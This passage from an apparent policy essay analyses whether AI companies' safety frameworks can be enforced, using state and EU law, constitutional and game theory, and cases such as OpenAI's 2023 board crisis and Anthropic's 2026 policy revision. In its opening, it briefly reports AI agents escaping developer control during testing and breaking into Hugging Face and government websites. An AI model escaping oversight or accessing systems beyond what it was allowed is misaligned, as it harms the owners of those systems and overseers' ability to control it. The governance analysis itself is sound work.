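The case also shows limits on what an enforcer can learn. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to Regulatory Oversight, these include a model deceptively bypassing its developer's controls outside testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, so a developer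 might dispute whether it had to report a similar incident.

An attorney general may not be fully independent of the industry either. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that AI investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a projected surplus, and that half of that investment was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. California sued anyway, which counts in its favour. But it sued on behalf of the people of California, although the incidents it cites include unauthorised access to Australian government websites. Beneficiaries abroad would have to rely on an order protecting Californians to protect them too.

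### New York, Illinois, Europe and the White House

New York's RAISE Act cannot be enforced until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it closely resembles California's law. Large developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could not have avoided that rule by revising its framework. The amendments removed the rule, and the remaining law, like California's, covers breaches and misstatements but leaves revisions of the framework to the company.

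Other states are adding measures. Illinois has SB 315, and California's governor signed two more bills on AI safeguards in the autumn of 2026. For each, a designer should check whether a company's revised framework must still meet some minimum and who can sue if it does not.

The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum in general terms. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to the public. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this, and companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office access to each update.

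The duty to reduce systemic risks comes from the act itself, so a company that weakened its framework could violate the law even if it followed the new version exactly. The act comes closer than the other laws discussed here to limiting how companies revise their frameworks. But it doesn't preserve any particular promise, and a company could argue that a different safeguard reduces the risk just as well.

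The European Commission gained power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. But the act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so it is harder to apply to an unreleased model, such as one of the two in the Hugging Face incident.

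The White House accord of September 2026 is much weaker. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that it was a "statement of principles" under which the companies would voluntarily hold themselves to "robust internal controls". It gives nobody a right to sue over a breach and sets no limits on revising it. At most, a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord might face a deception claim under state law.

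The same administration has tried to weaken the states' enforcement. Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and California has opposed several federal attempts to do so. Companies have also gone to court. The American Bazaar reported that a judge refused xAI's request to suspend a related California law, which requires AI companies to disclose a summary of their training data. The judge found that xAI had not shown that its free-speech and trade-secret arguments were likely to succeed. This early ruling is encouraging for disclosure laws, but it does not settle whether a state could dictate what a safety framework promises.

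An outside authority can therefore bind a company in a way that nobody can bind a sovereign state, but only through rules that the company cannot change. California and the EU have begun to write such rules for breaches and misstatements. The only one that applies when a company revises its commitments is the EU's general duty to reduce risk.

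## Testing whether a commitment could enforce itself

Where no outside authority stops a company from rewriting its safety framework, a commitment has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the company's leaders expect to lose more by dropping it than by keeping it. The English Crown's promises to its lenders became self-enforcing after 1688. Political scientists have tried to work out what makes a constitution self-enforcing.

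Few constitutions enforce themselves for long. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that about half of the democratic constitutions adopted from 1789 to 2005 failed within sixteen years. A company that copies constitutional wording therefore needs to know what else the lasting constitutions had.

### Constitutions as coordination

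The American political theorist Russell Hardin argued in 1989 that a constitution cannot be an ordinary contract, since no court above the state can enforce it. He thought it worked more like a convention, such as driving on the right, which people follow because they expect others to and would gain nothing by switching alone. The political scientist Peter Ordeshook similarly argued in 1992 that a constitution helps people settle on one of several possible stable arrangements.

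If they are right, a constitutional text matters mainly as a focal point, a publicly known rule that lets many people recognise a violation and expect one another to respond. Someone who sees soldiers close a newspaper may be appalled but stay at home because she thinks nobody else will protest. A rule that everyone knows gives her a reason to think others will.

Focal points work better against a breach than against a revision, because a board that weakens a safety framework through the permitted procedure has not broken any rule. A designer can partly fix this by adding a clear rule about revisions. The company could state, for example, that removing a promise to halt development counts as a violation unless a named outside body has agreed. Staff who objected could then point to a definite rule.

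Somebody also has to announce that a violation has happened. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast argue that law can exist without a central enforcer, as it did to a significant degree in ancient Athens, medieval Iceland and gold-rush California. Ordinary people punished offenders, for instance by refusing to deal with them. This works only if people agree on what deserves punishment, so Hadfield and Weingast give a central place to a "classification institution", an identifiable person or body that labels conduct lawful or unlawful under clear, open and stable rules.

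AI companies mostly lack such a body for revisions. When a company weakens a threshold, its spokespeople can call the change a clarification, and each employee has to guess whether colleagues disagree. A reviewer who publicly ruled on whether each policy change weakened a commitment would do more to help people act together than the compliance review Anthropic plans.

### A ruler and two groups

The standard model of how rulers escape their constitutions comes from the political scientist Barry Weingast's 1997 paper *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*. In the model, a ruler decides whether to take wealth from two groups of citizens. The ruler must back down if both groups resist, but a group that resists alone fails. A group loses something by resisting whether or not it succeeds.

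Cason and Mui (2012) assign payoffs to the game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. When a seizure succeeds, the victim loses 6 and the leader gains 3, because half of the wealth disappears. The leader can also take from only one group and give 1 of the 3 to the other to buy its support.

If the players meet only once, the bribe works. The group that receives it gains nothing by resisting, and the victim knows this, so it doesn't resist either. The game has three stable outcomes, in which no player would do better by changing course alone. The leader mistreats at least one group in all three.

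Weingast's solution depends on the players meeting repeatedly. Each group resists every seizure, even one that takes only from the other group, as long as the other does too. A group that fails to resist once loses the other's support for good, and the ruler then takes from both. With Cason and Mui's numbers, this threat is enough to keep both groups resisting if the players give the next round more than a quarter of the weight they give the current one.

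### Staff, investors and a broken commitment

A similar game, with numbers invented for illustration, shows what could go wrong inside an AI company. Suppose management breaks a safety commitment, and a challenge succeeds only if staff and investors both join it. Each group that challenges loses 1, in time, money or damaged relations. If the breach stands, each group loses 3.

The table gives the result for staff first and for investors second, in three versions of the game.

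| | Both challenge | Only staff challenge | Only investors challenge | Nobody challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups lose 3 from the breach | −1, −1 | −4, −3 | −3, −4 | −3, −3 |
| Investors gain 2 from the breach | −1, −1 | −4, +2 | −3, +1 | −3, +2 |
| Investors gain 2 but pay a penalty of 4 if the breach stands | −1, −1 | −4, −2 | −3, −3 | −3, −2 |

When both groups lose from the breach, "both challenge" and "nobody challenges" are both stable outcomes. If investors challenge, staff do better by joining them, because they lose 1 instead of 3. If investors stay quiet, staff do better by staying quiet too, because challenging alone would lose them 4 instead of 3. Staff therefore do better by challenging if they think there is more than a one-in-three chance that investors will join. A clear and public commitment raises that estimate, which makes it more likely that both groups challenge,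 the better outcome for both.

Now suppose investors gain 2 from the breach, perhaps because the company releases a profitable model earlier. If staff challenge the breach, investors lose 1 by joining them and gain 2 by keeping quiet. If staff don't challenge it, investors gain 1 by challenging and 2 by keeping quiet. Investors therefore never challenge, however the commitment is worded. Staff would lose 4 by challenging alone and 3 by keeping quiet, so they keep quiet too and the breach stands.

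A large enough penalty on investors changes this. Investors gain 2 when the breach stands and lose 1 when they help to stop it, so a penalty above 3 makes joining worthwhile when staff also challenge. With a penalty of 4, as in the table's last row, joint challenge is stable again. "Nobody challenges" is also stable, though, and investors would join only if they thought staff were more likely than not to act. The parties therefore still need a focal point to reach joint challenge.

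Few existing penalties are that large. The company, and indirectly its investors, would pay California's penalty for breaking a framework, but even the maximum is tiny compared with several months of revenue from a leading model.

The same arithmetic applies to staff who own shares. A group has a reason to join a successful challenge only if it would lose more from the breach than from the challenge. If a rising share price gave staff back more than 2 of the 3 they lose, they would not challenge even if every investor supported them. Bandeira (2024) observes in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* that it remains unclear when powerful leaders will obey limits that other self-interested people have to enforce. This is a practical concern for the many AI companies that pay staff partly in shares.

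### What people did in the laboratory

Real people don't always follow their material interests, and Cason and Mui tested how much that helps. They ran 42 sessions with 378 participants, mostly students at an American and an Australian university, who played the ruler's game for money over about 50 rounds. They also compared the results with those of 144 people in earlier sessions, where the computer formed new groups every round.

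Repetition helped less than Weingast's theory might suggest. Leaders still tried to divide the other two players at least half the time. Attempts to take from both at once were rare after the first ten rounds, probably because the two players had often worked together to defeat earlier attempts.

Leaders also learned to punish anyone who refused a bribe. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the leader took from somebody in at least six rounds. In nine of these games, only the bribed player resisted the first attempt, and in eight of the nine the leader then made that player the next victim. Weingast had considered how repetition helps the two groups cooperate, but not how it helps the ruler retaliate.

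Resistance worked when it lasted. In 30 games the leader tried to divide the players but ended up leaving them alone, and in 26 of those games the bribed player had resisted.

Two changes to the game made resistance more common. In one, the computer shuffled the players' labels each round, so the leader could not tell who had refused a bribe earlier. In the other, the two players could privately signal to each other whether they meant to resist. The signals were not binding, but they substantially reduced the leaders' attempts, and the bribed player's signal mattered most. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) replaced each player with a group that had to decide together, and found the same rates of resistance and of divide-and-rule. That makes the result more relevant to companies, where staff and investors also decide in groups.

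An investor who objects to a breach at an AI company may worry about being left out of the next funding round, and an employee may worry about promotion. The experiments suggest giving both groups a way to communicate that management cannot monitor and a way to object anonymously. Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel gives staff some of the second protection, but its reports go to the company, and it does not connect staff with investors.

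The students played for only about $25 to $40, so the direction of these effects probably carries over to investors with billions at stake better than their size does.

### What Magna Carta needed

In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Mittal and Weingast (2013) set out conditions for a constitution to survive. It must limit what is at stake in politics, so that losing power is bearable. Citizens must agree about the limits on government and be ready to defend them. The constitution must also adapt as circumstances change.

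The economists Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta*, use a closely related set of three conditions.

- Clear and public: the constitution sets limits that are clear enough for everyone to recognise a violation, and people know about them.
- Mutual benefit: both the ruler and the citizens who make the bargain expect to be better off under it.
- Inclusive: it serves every group whose help a successful rebellion would need.

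England is a useful comparison because its kings issued several versions of Magna Carta and the first one failed. King John accepted it in 1215 after rebel barons seized London. Within about three months he had rejected its limits and the country was at war again.

The charter of 1215 was inclusive. It protected clergy, knights, towns and free men in general, because the barons needed their support. But it promised to abolish "evil customs" in the royal forests without saying which customs were evil, and to return property that the king had seized "unjustly" without defining the word. Few copies circulated, so most people knew little about its contents.

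The bargain also gave John almost nothing except relief from the rebellion. One clause let a court of 25 barons, chosen by the barons themselves, seize the king's property if he broke the charter. Leeson and Suarez argue that this made the agreement so bad for John that he preferred to risk another war.

Later versions of Magna Carta dropped the court of 25 barons and the clauses on past seizures, and a separate charter set the rules for the forests. Officials had the text read aloud in county courts. In 1225 Henry III needed an army to defend his lands in France, and the barons agreed to pay for it if he reissued the charter under his own seal. This time both sides got something they wanted, and later kings confirmed the 1225 version for decades.

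One country's history cannot establish three general conditions, and Leeson and Suarez don't claim to explain everything about the charter's survival. John's death in 1216 also left a child king, whose guardians had their own reasons to make peace. Still, the conditions help identify real weaknesses in safety frameworks.

Clarity is one of them. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently" reduce the risk of a "High" model before releasing it, and that word is as open to argument as "unjustly" was.

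The condition of mutual benefit is harder to meet. Magna Carta's failure in 1215 should worry people who want the strictest possible checks, because a company that accepts a severe commitment during a scandal may likewise start looking for a way out once the scandal passes. Anthropic's old promise to pause probably didn't meet this condition either, since a company that pauses alone gives up its market position and gets little in return.

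Leaders can still gain from limits on their own power. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a leader who needs supporters to win power and is then tempted to cheat them of their reward. Supporters foresee this, so a leader whom nobody can judge attracts little help. He does better if he organises his supporters into a court that could remove him from power.

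AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety, so a founder might recruit better by giving staff real power to remove him. But Myerson's court exists to make sure the leader pays his supporters. Staff with that power would use it first to defend what the company had promised them, and would protect a safety commitment only if they saw it as one of those promises.

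### When an open fight looks better

Leaders can also abandon the rules because they expect to win without them. Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, asks when two parties to a recurring dispute will settle it by constitutional means. He finds that they will do so only if neither cares too much about the dispute relative to the cost of open conflict, and neither would have too large an advantage in one. He uses the result to explain why the southern American states seceded in 1861 and why German democracy collapsed in 1933.

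If the same party always holds power, as management usually does in a company, Grossman's condition for that party to keep to the rules reduces to:

1 − X ≤ (ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (X − Q + C/α)

Here X is the share of the disputed matter that the rules allow the party to have, between 0 and 1. Q is its chance of winning an open fight, C is its loss from the fight itself, α is how much the dispute matters to it, and ρ is the weight it gives to the next round relative to this one. The left side is what the party could gain now by ignoring the rules, and the right side is what it would lose later because the other party would stop cooperating.

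In an illustrative case, management gets 0.6 of what it wants under the commitment, would win an open fight six times in ten, and weights the next round at 0.8 of the current one. The cost of a fight divided by the importance of the dispute is 0.2. Management could gain 0.4 today by breaking the commitment but would lose 0.8 later, so it keeps it. If the dispute becomes four times as important, the later loss falls to 0.2 and management breaks the commitment. It also breaks the commitment if its chance of winning a fight rises to nine in ten, because it then expects to gain from the fight.

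An AI company might go through both changes. The dispute becomes more important to management as the company's models near a threshold, and management's chance of winning a fight may rise if the company grows rich enough to replace staff who resign. A commitment that looked self-enforcing when the company made it could stop being so even if no one acted in bad faith.

### Whether companies keep their rules better than governments

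The theory so far treats a company as a small state with the same weaknesses. In *Government, clubs, and constitutions*, Leeson (2011) instead contrasts governments with clubs, which are private organisations that people choose to join and that govern their members by contract. Miners, settlers and wagon trains formed such clubs in the nineteenth-century American West before the federal government arrived. Leeson thinks clubs keep to their constitutions better than governments do, for three reasons.

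1. Clubs have owners, who lose income when members leave because the club has broken its rules.
2. Clubs compete, so a dissatisfied member can go somewhere else.
3. People sort themselves into clubs with others who share their aims, so members tend to agree on what counts as a violation and can punish it together, for example by leaving at the same time.

He says that a government collects taxes from people who can't easily leave, and that its revenue depends on how much they produce rather than on whether it respects the constitution.

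Parts of this fit AI companies well. If a business customer discovers that its supplier trained models on its confidential data after promising not to, it can move to a competitor, and the supplier's owners will lose money. Staff also seem to sort themselves among companies. If researchers who care about safety gather at one company, they are more likely to agree that a revision has gone too far, but the other companies may then have nobody who objects.

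Leeson's first reason fails for a commitment that protects outsiders. Customers punish a company for breaking promises that matter to them, but a promise to hold back a dangerous model mostly protects other people. Customers may even prefer the breach, because it gives them a better model sooner. In the game with staff and investors, a drop in sales could act as the penalty that gets investors to uphold the commitment again, but here sales might rise.

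Leeson accepts that clubs do some harm to outsiders, but argues that governments do worse, since voters and legislators also make decisions that harm other people. That may be a fair comparison of clubs and governments as suppliers of roads or courts, but it doesn't help someone judge whether a company will keep a particular promise to outsiders. His other mechanism, competition, is one of the pressures that lead AI companies to weaken their commitments.

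### Outsiders in a self-enforcing bargain

Suppose the invented game had a third group, the possible victims of a weapon someone builds with the company's model, who would lose 300 from the breach. None of the numbers in the table would change. The victims have no move to make, so their loss affects the result only as far as staff or investors care about it.

The theory itself has the same gap. A constitution is inclusive, in Leeson and Suarez's sense, if it serves the groups whose help a rebellion would need. It can leave out other groups without becoming any less stable.

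In 1201, 14 years before Magna Carta, King John confirmed a charter that let England's small Jewish community live in the country, move about freely and hold property. In 1290 Edward I broke the charter by expelling them all. The barons, whose power made Magna Carta enforceable, had used that power to get the expulsion in return for agreeing to a new tax.

The United States is a comparable case. Mittal and Weingast find that by about 1800 its democracy was self-enforcing except on the issue of slavery, which eventually led to civil war. It became self-enforcing again, for white men, after the Compromise of 1877, which ended the federal military protection of Black citizens in the South. The bargain was stable partly because the two sides stopped fighting over the treatment of Black Southerners, who had little say in it.

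A company's staff and investors could reach a similar understanding. They might defend promises about pay, share sales and the treatment of customers, but let the biological safeguards lapse. To people inside the company, the constitution would still seem to be working well.

A designer can reduce the risk by tying the protection of outsiders to something that insiders want. Business customers have a strong interest in testing whether a model can break into computer systems, because the systems might be theirs, but much less interest in testing whether it can help with biological weapons. If the commitment requires one independent review that covers both before any release, customers who defend the review also defend the biological tests. The board could still split the review later, but it would have to do so openly, and customers might ask why.

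### Giving the commitment to an organisation

Another way to protect outsiders is to give some organisation a reason to fight for them. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), the legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg studied whether this works for constitutional rights. They compared what constitutions promise on six political rights with how governments behave, across many countries. People exercise some of these rights, such as the rights to form unions and political parties, through organisations, but can exercise others, such as free speech, alone.

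Chilton and Versteeg found that governments tended to respect the organisational rights better where the constitution contained them, but they found no such association for the individual rights. They argue that a union has members, money and a strong motive, because it could not survive without the right to exist. A person whose speech the government suppresses usually has none of these advantages.

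The finding is limited because countries with strong unions may be the ones that write union rights into their constitutions, and statistical methods can only partly correct for that. Chilton and Versteeg also caution in their later book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), that organisations can often slow a determined government without being able to stop it.

A promise to halt at a capability threshold resembles an individual right, in that no organisation depends on it to survive. Several kinds of organisation could help defend it.

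- **Outside evaluators**, such as METR, would notice at once if a company withdrew their access to its models, and they can publish what happened. But they are small, and they need the company's cooperation to do their work.
- **A union or staff association** could impose the highest cost, by organising a refusal to work on a release. Its members' shares may pull the other way, so it would need to adopt the safety commitments as aims of its own.
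- **Professional associations of biologists or public health doctors** have members in many countries, who would have to deal with an outbreak. They have little direct hold over a company unless their members refuse to help it with testing.
- **Liability insurers** would have to pay some of the victims, so their losses would rise with the harm to outsiders. This works only where the law makes the company liable and the policy covers the harm.

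Evaluators come closest to the union in Chilton and Versteeg's explanation, provided that the company's promise gives a particular organisation something to lose. A promise to give a named evaluator thirty days with every new model before release would meet this condition. If the promise is in a contract, the evaluator could also refuse a revision, so long as it does not depend on that company for most of its income.

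## Checking who acted together when AI companies changed course

The coordination game predicts that staff and investors will defend a rule when both would lose from its breach, and let it go when one of them gains from the breach. We can test this because people in and around AI companies have acted together in public several times since 2023. For each episode, it helps to know whether there was a clear public rule, who could see that someone had broken it, what people stood to lose by acting, and who gained from the change.

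### OpenAI's staff against its board

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors answered to a mission of making advanced AI benefit all humanity, rather than to investors. They could dismiss the chief executive, and a majority could remove any fellow director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. In its announcement, the board said it had lost confidence in him and recalled that the company "was deliberately structured to advance our mission". It also said he had not been consistently candid, but it gave no example and named no safety commitment that he had broken.

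By the end of the following Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that it could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. The signers wanted the board to appoint two new independent directors, bring back Altman and Greg Brockman, and then resign in full. Brockman, the company's president, had quit in support of Altman.

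Microsoft, OpenAI's main corporate partner and investor, had offered Altman and Brockman a new AI group to run. In the letter, which Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quoted, staff wrote that Microsoft had promised places there for all OpenAI employees. Leaving a job is usually expensive, but they could threaten to resign and still expect to keep their colleagues, their chief executive and their salaries.

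In May 2026, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had feared a mass departure and had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a rival or joining Google, according to Courthouse News. Musk's lawyer called Nadella instrumental in Altman's return. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and said he had been trying to stabilise OpenAI. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't settle what Microsoft intended. The job offer lowered the risk of signing whether or not Nadella meant it as pressure.

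Staff also had money at stake. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that the dismissal put the deal in doubt. The buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, and the deal was back on track once Altman returned, according to The Information. If the 770 employees had sold the full $1 billion of stock, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. Other shareholders could sell too, so the average was probably lower, but it was still a large sum to lose over a dispute that nobody had explained.

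The directors held out through Monday and gave way late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman stayed off the new board at first and accepted an internal investigation. The investigation concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he then rejoined the board. The company released no written report.

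The crisis shows that staff can coordinate, and that they did so against the board meant to guard the mission. The directors kept their legal power to choose a chief executive throughout, but they could not make employees stay. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

The staff did not necessarily care more about money than about safety. They accused the directors of lacking care for the mission. According to the longer text of the letter in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they also objected that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The remark is defensible as a reading of a non-profit's duties, but few employees would trust a board that made it without explaining what had gone wrong.

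The directors had reasons for removing Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had been weighing his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before he voted for the removal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that a series of small interactions had made her doubt whether she could trust Altman. Helen Toner, who also voted to remove him, said that safety had lost priority as OpenAI added a for-profit business. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reported both depositions more than two years after the staff had to choose a side.

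In November 2023, Altman had crossed no clear public line, and only the directors and a few executives could judge his conduct. Everyone could see the dismissal, so it became the focal point. Staff risked little by acting because of Microsoft's offer, but they might have lost the share sale by staying quiet. Investors wanted the same outcome. This is the version of the game in which both groups lose, except that staff and investors were resisting the board, the mission's guardian, as it used its power.

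The size of the majority probably overstates how many people were enthusiastic. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Anyone who didn't sign would also have stood out once most of their colleagues had. Sutskever signed the letter even though it opposed a decision he had helped to make.

Anyone who gives a trust or special board power over executives should plan for this. The body needs grounds for dismissal that staff have seen in advance, and evidence that it can publish on the day it dismisses someone. It should expect to be weakest when a share sale is pending or a large investor is ready to hire the whole workforce. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would face the same problem if the directors it chose ever dismissed a popular chief executive.

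### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's revision of February 2026 removed its promise to pause, a public line of the kind that OpenAI's crisis lacked. When a critic complained in 2023 that the conditions for pausing were vague, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Anthropic announced the removal and newspapers reported it, so anyone interested could see the change.

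People still disagreed about what they had seen. The blogger Zvi collected the reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and they show how much room for interpretation the word "commitment" had left. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn, while the Wall Street Journal's headline was that Anthropic "Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". Hubinger said he had claimed only that the lines were clear, never that they could not move. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that no version of the policy explained what breaking a commitment would mean in a document that the company expected to amend. The threshold was public, but there was no equally public rule for changing it.

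The Anthropic employees whom Zvi quotes mostly defended the new policy. Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the original but thought the replacement was better, and he criticised himself and his colleagues for presenting the old promises as more ironclad than they were. Sam Bowman, a researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be. According to Thomas, early discussion of a similar policy was open to staff from January 2025, and many could read near-final drafts for at least three months. Employees who wanted to organise against the change therefore had far more time than OpenAI's staff had needed, though outsiders can't tell how many objected privately.

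Critics outside the company were angrier, but they wanted different things. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment they could not back out of. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but he wanted the company held to account for having made the promise. Zvi says that essentially none of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would. The AI researcher known as davidad went further and argued that racing had become the right move. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the plans for more public reporting on risk, but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

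Anthropic's old promise served as a focal point that made the retreat fairly easy to recognise, but critics couldn't tell from it what other critics would do. They had not agreed beforehand on a response, such as refusing to join the company or ending a contract, so each chose their own, usually writing something.

Zvi responded by treating Anthropic's future promises as statements of intent, and Habryka objected when Thomas began using the word "committed" again in the same discussion. Such distrust harms a company that recruits people who care about safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had used the old commitments to recruit such people and to dismiss critics. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but declined to discuss Ó hÉigeartaigh's suggestion that it had also helped raise money.

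None of the critics Zvi quotes describes a material penalty, such as a cancelled contract or a withdrawn investment. His collection hardly covers investors and customers, so it can't show whether either group minded. Most probably didn't, because the revision made Anthropic less likely to hold back a product they wanted to buy or profit from. Staff who owned shares gained too. Outside beneficiaries lost a protection, and their advocates had no vote, contract or lawsuit to use.

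Reputational damage can also fall on the wrong company. A reader of Zvi's post complained that people were attacking Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more harshly than they attacked OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety seriously. If critics behave this way, a cautious company may learn to promise less. The timing may also have softened the reaction, because some of the same critics were praising Anthropic for standing up to the Department of Defense over military uses of Claude.

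That dispute produced a joint letter from a different group of employees, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff whose companies were reportedly negotiating to take the contract terms that Anthropic had refused. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they added, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This is almost exactly the ruler's tactic in Weingast's model, and the signers responded with the remedy that helped in the laboratory, telling each other what they meant to do. They could also point to a line, the two limits that Anthropic had publicly refused to drop.

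### A letter from rival companies

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several competing companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

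The signers worried that AI systems might soon do AI research, and that their capabilities would then grow faster than anyone could control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing such development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and they explained that competitive pressure kept each company and country from doing so alone. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

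The researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google share is probably too high, because the staff figure seems to cover only DeepMind while the signers came from all of Google. Even so, it is far below the 97 per cent who signed in 2023. This is partly because the 2023 dismissal, at a company of 770 people, affected everyone's job and savings at once, whereas the 2026 statement concerned a policy that might never be used. Senior people were also far more likely to sign than the totals suggest.

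Signing carried little risk for most people because their employers approved, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the statement. Yet in a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. More of them would presumably be afraid to sign a letter accusing their employer of breaking its safety framework.

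The signers set no specific limit, and they disagreed about what they wanted. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate slowing could do more harm than good if governments improvised it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to human extinction. Zvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it for the signatures it attracted. He may be right, but it also meant that no company could be caught violating the text.

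The letter's main achievement was to show employees of rival companies that others shared their worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, saw this as its chief value, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote on the statement's website that coordination becomes possible once people in every company and in China know that the others also want to slow down. In the game's terms, the letter raised each group's estimate that the others would act, but it didn't specify when they should.

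The companies also stood to gain from a limit that binds everyone, because it would protect each of them from losing ground to a less careful rival and a government would have to enforce it. Their endorsements, even if sincere, are therefore weak evidence that a company would accept a limit on itself alone. A company can sometimes pause alone despite competition, since Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. But he was responding to an emergency his company had caused, and no rival had to agree.

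Two signers, Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google, pointed to antitrust law as an obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint decision to slow down could look like one. This may be why the signers wanted the federal government to act first. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws instead called on the companies to coordinate a slower pace themselves, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

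### What so few cases can't show

These episodes fit the forecast that people act together most readily when acting protects their own income, or at least doesn't threaten it. But they cannot establish it, because they all took place within three years at a few companies that hire from the same pool, and some of the same people took part in more than one. Jakub Pachocki, for example, resigned in support of Altman in 2023 and signed the 2026 statement as OpenAI's chief scientist. His two decisions are a reason not to read the 2023 letter as a vote against safety.

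In OpenAI's crisis, loyalty to Altman, distrust of a silent board, Microsoft's offer and the share sale all pushed staff in the same direction, so the outcome does not show which mattered most. At Anthropic, either self-interest or a sincere belief that the old policy was bad would have led to the same public defence of the new one.

Outsiders would also rarely hear of it if employees talked executives out of weakening a safeguard before any public announcement. The known cases therefore probably make staff look less effective at defending safety commitments than they are.

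None of these cases involved a company plainly breaking a written safety commitment in view of its staff while investors profited and no rival stood ready to hire everyone who objected. Designers most need to know about that situation, but so far the only evidence on it comes from the theory and from experiments in which students played for small sums.

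## Judging exit and voice as restraints on a company

OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to resign together, while critics of Anthropic's 2026 revision mostly published their objections. The economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving an organisation that is getting worse, as when a customer switches brands or a citizen emigrates. Voice means staying and pressing for change by complaining, voting or protesting.

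### Hirschman's theory

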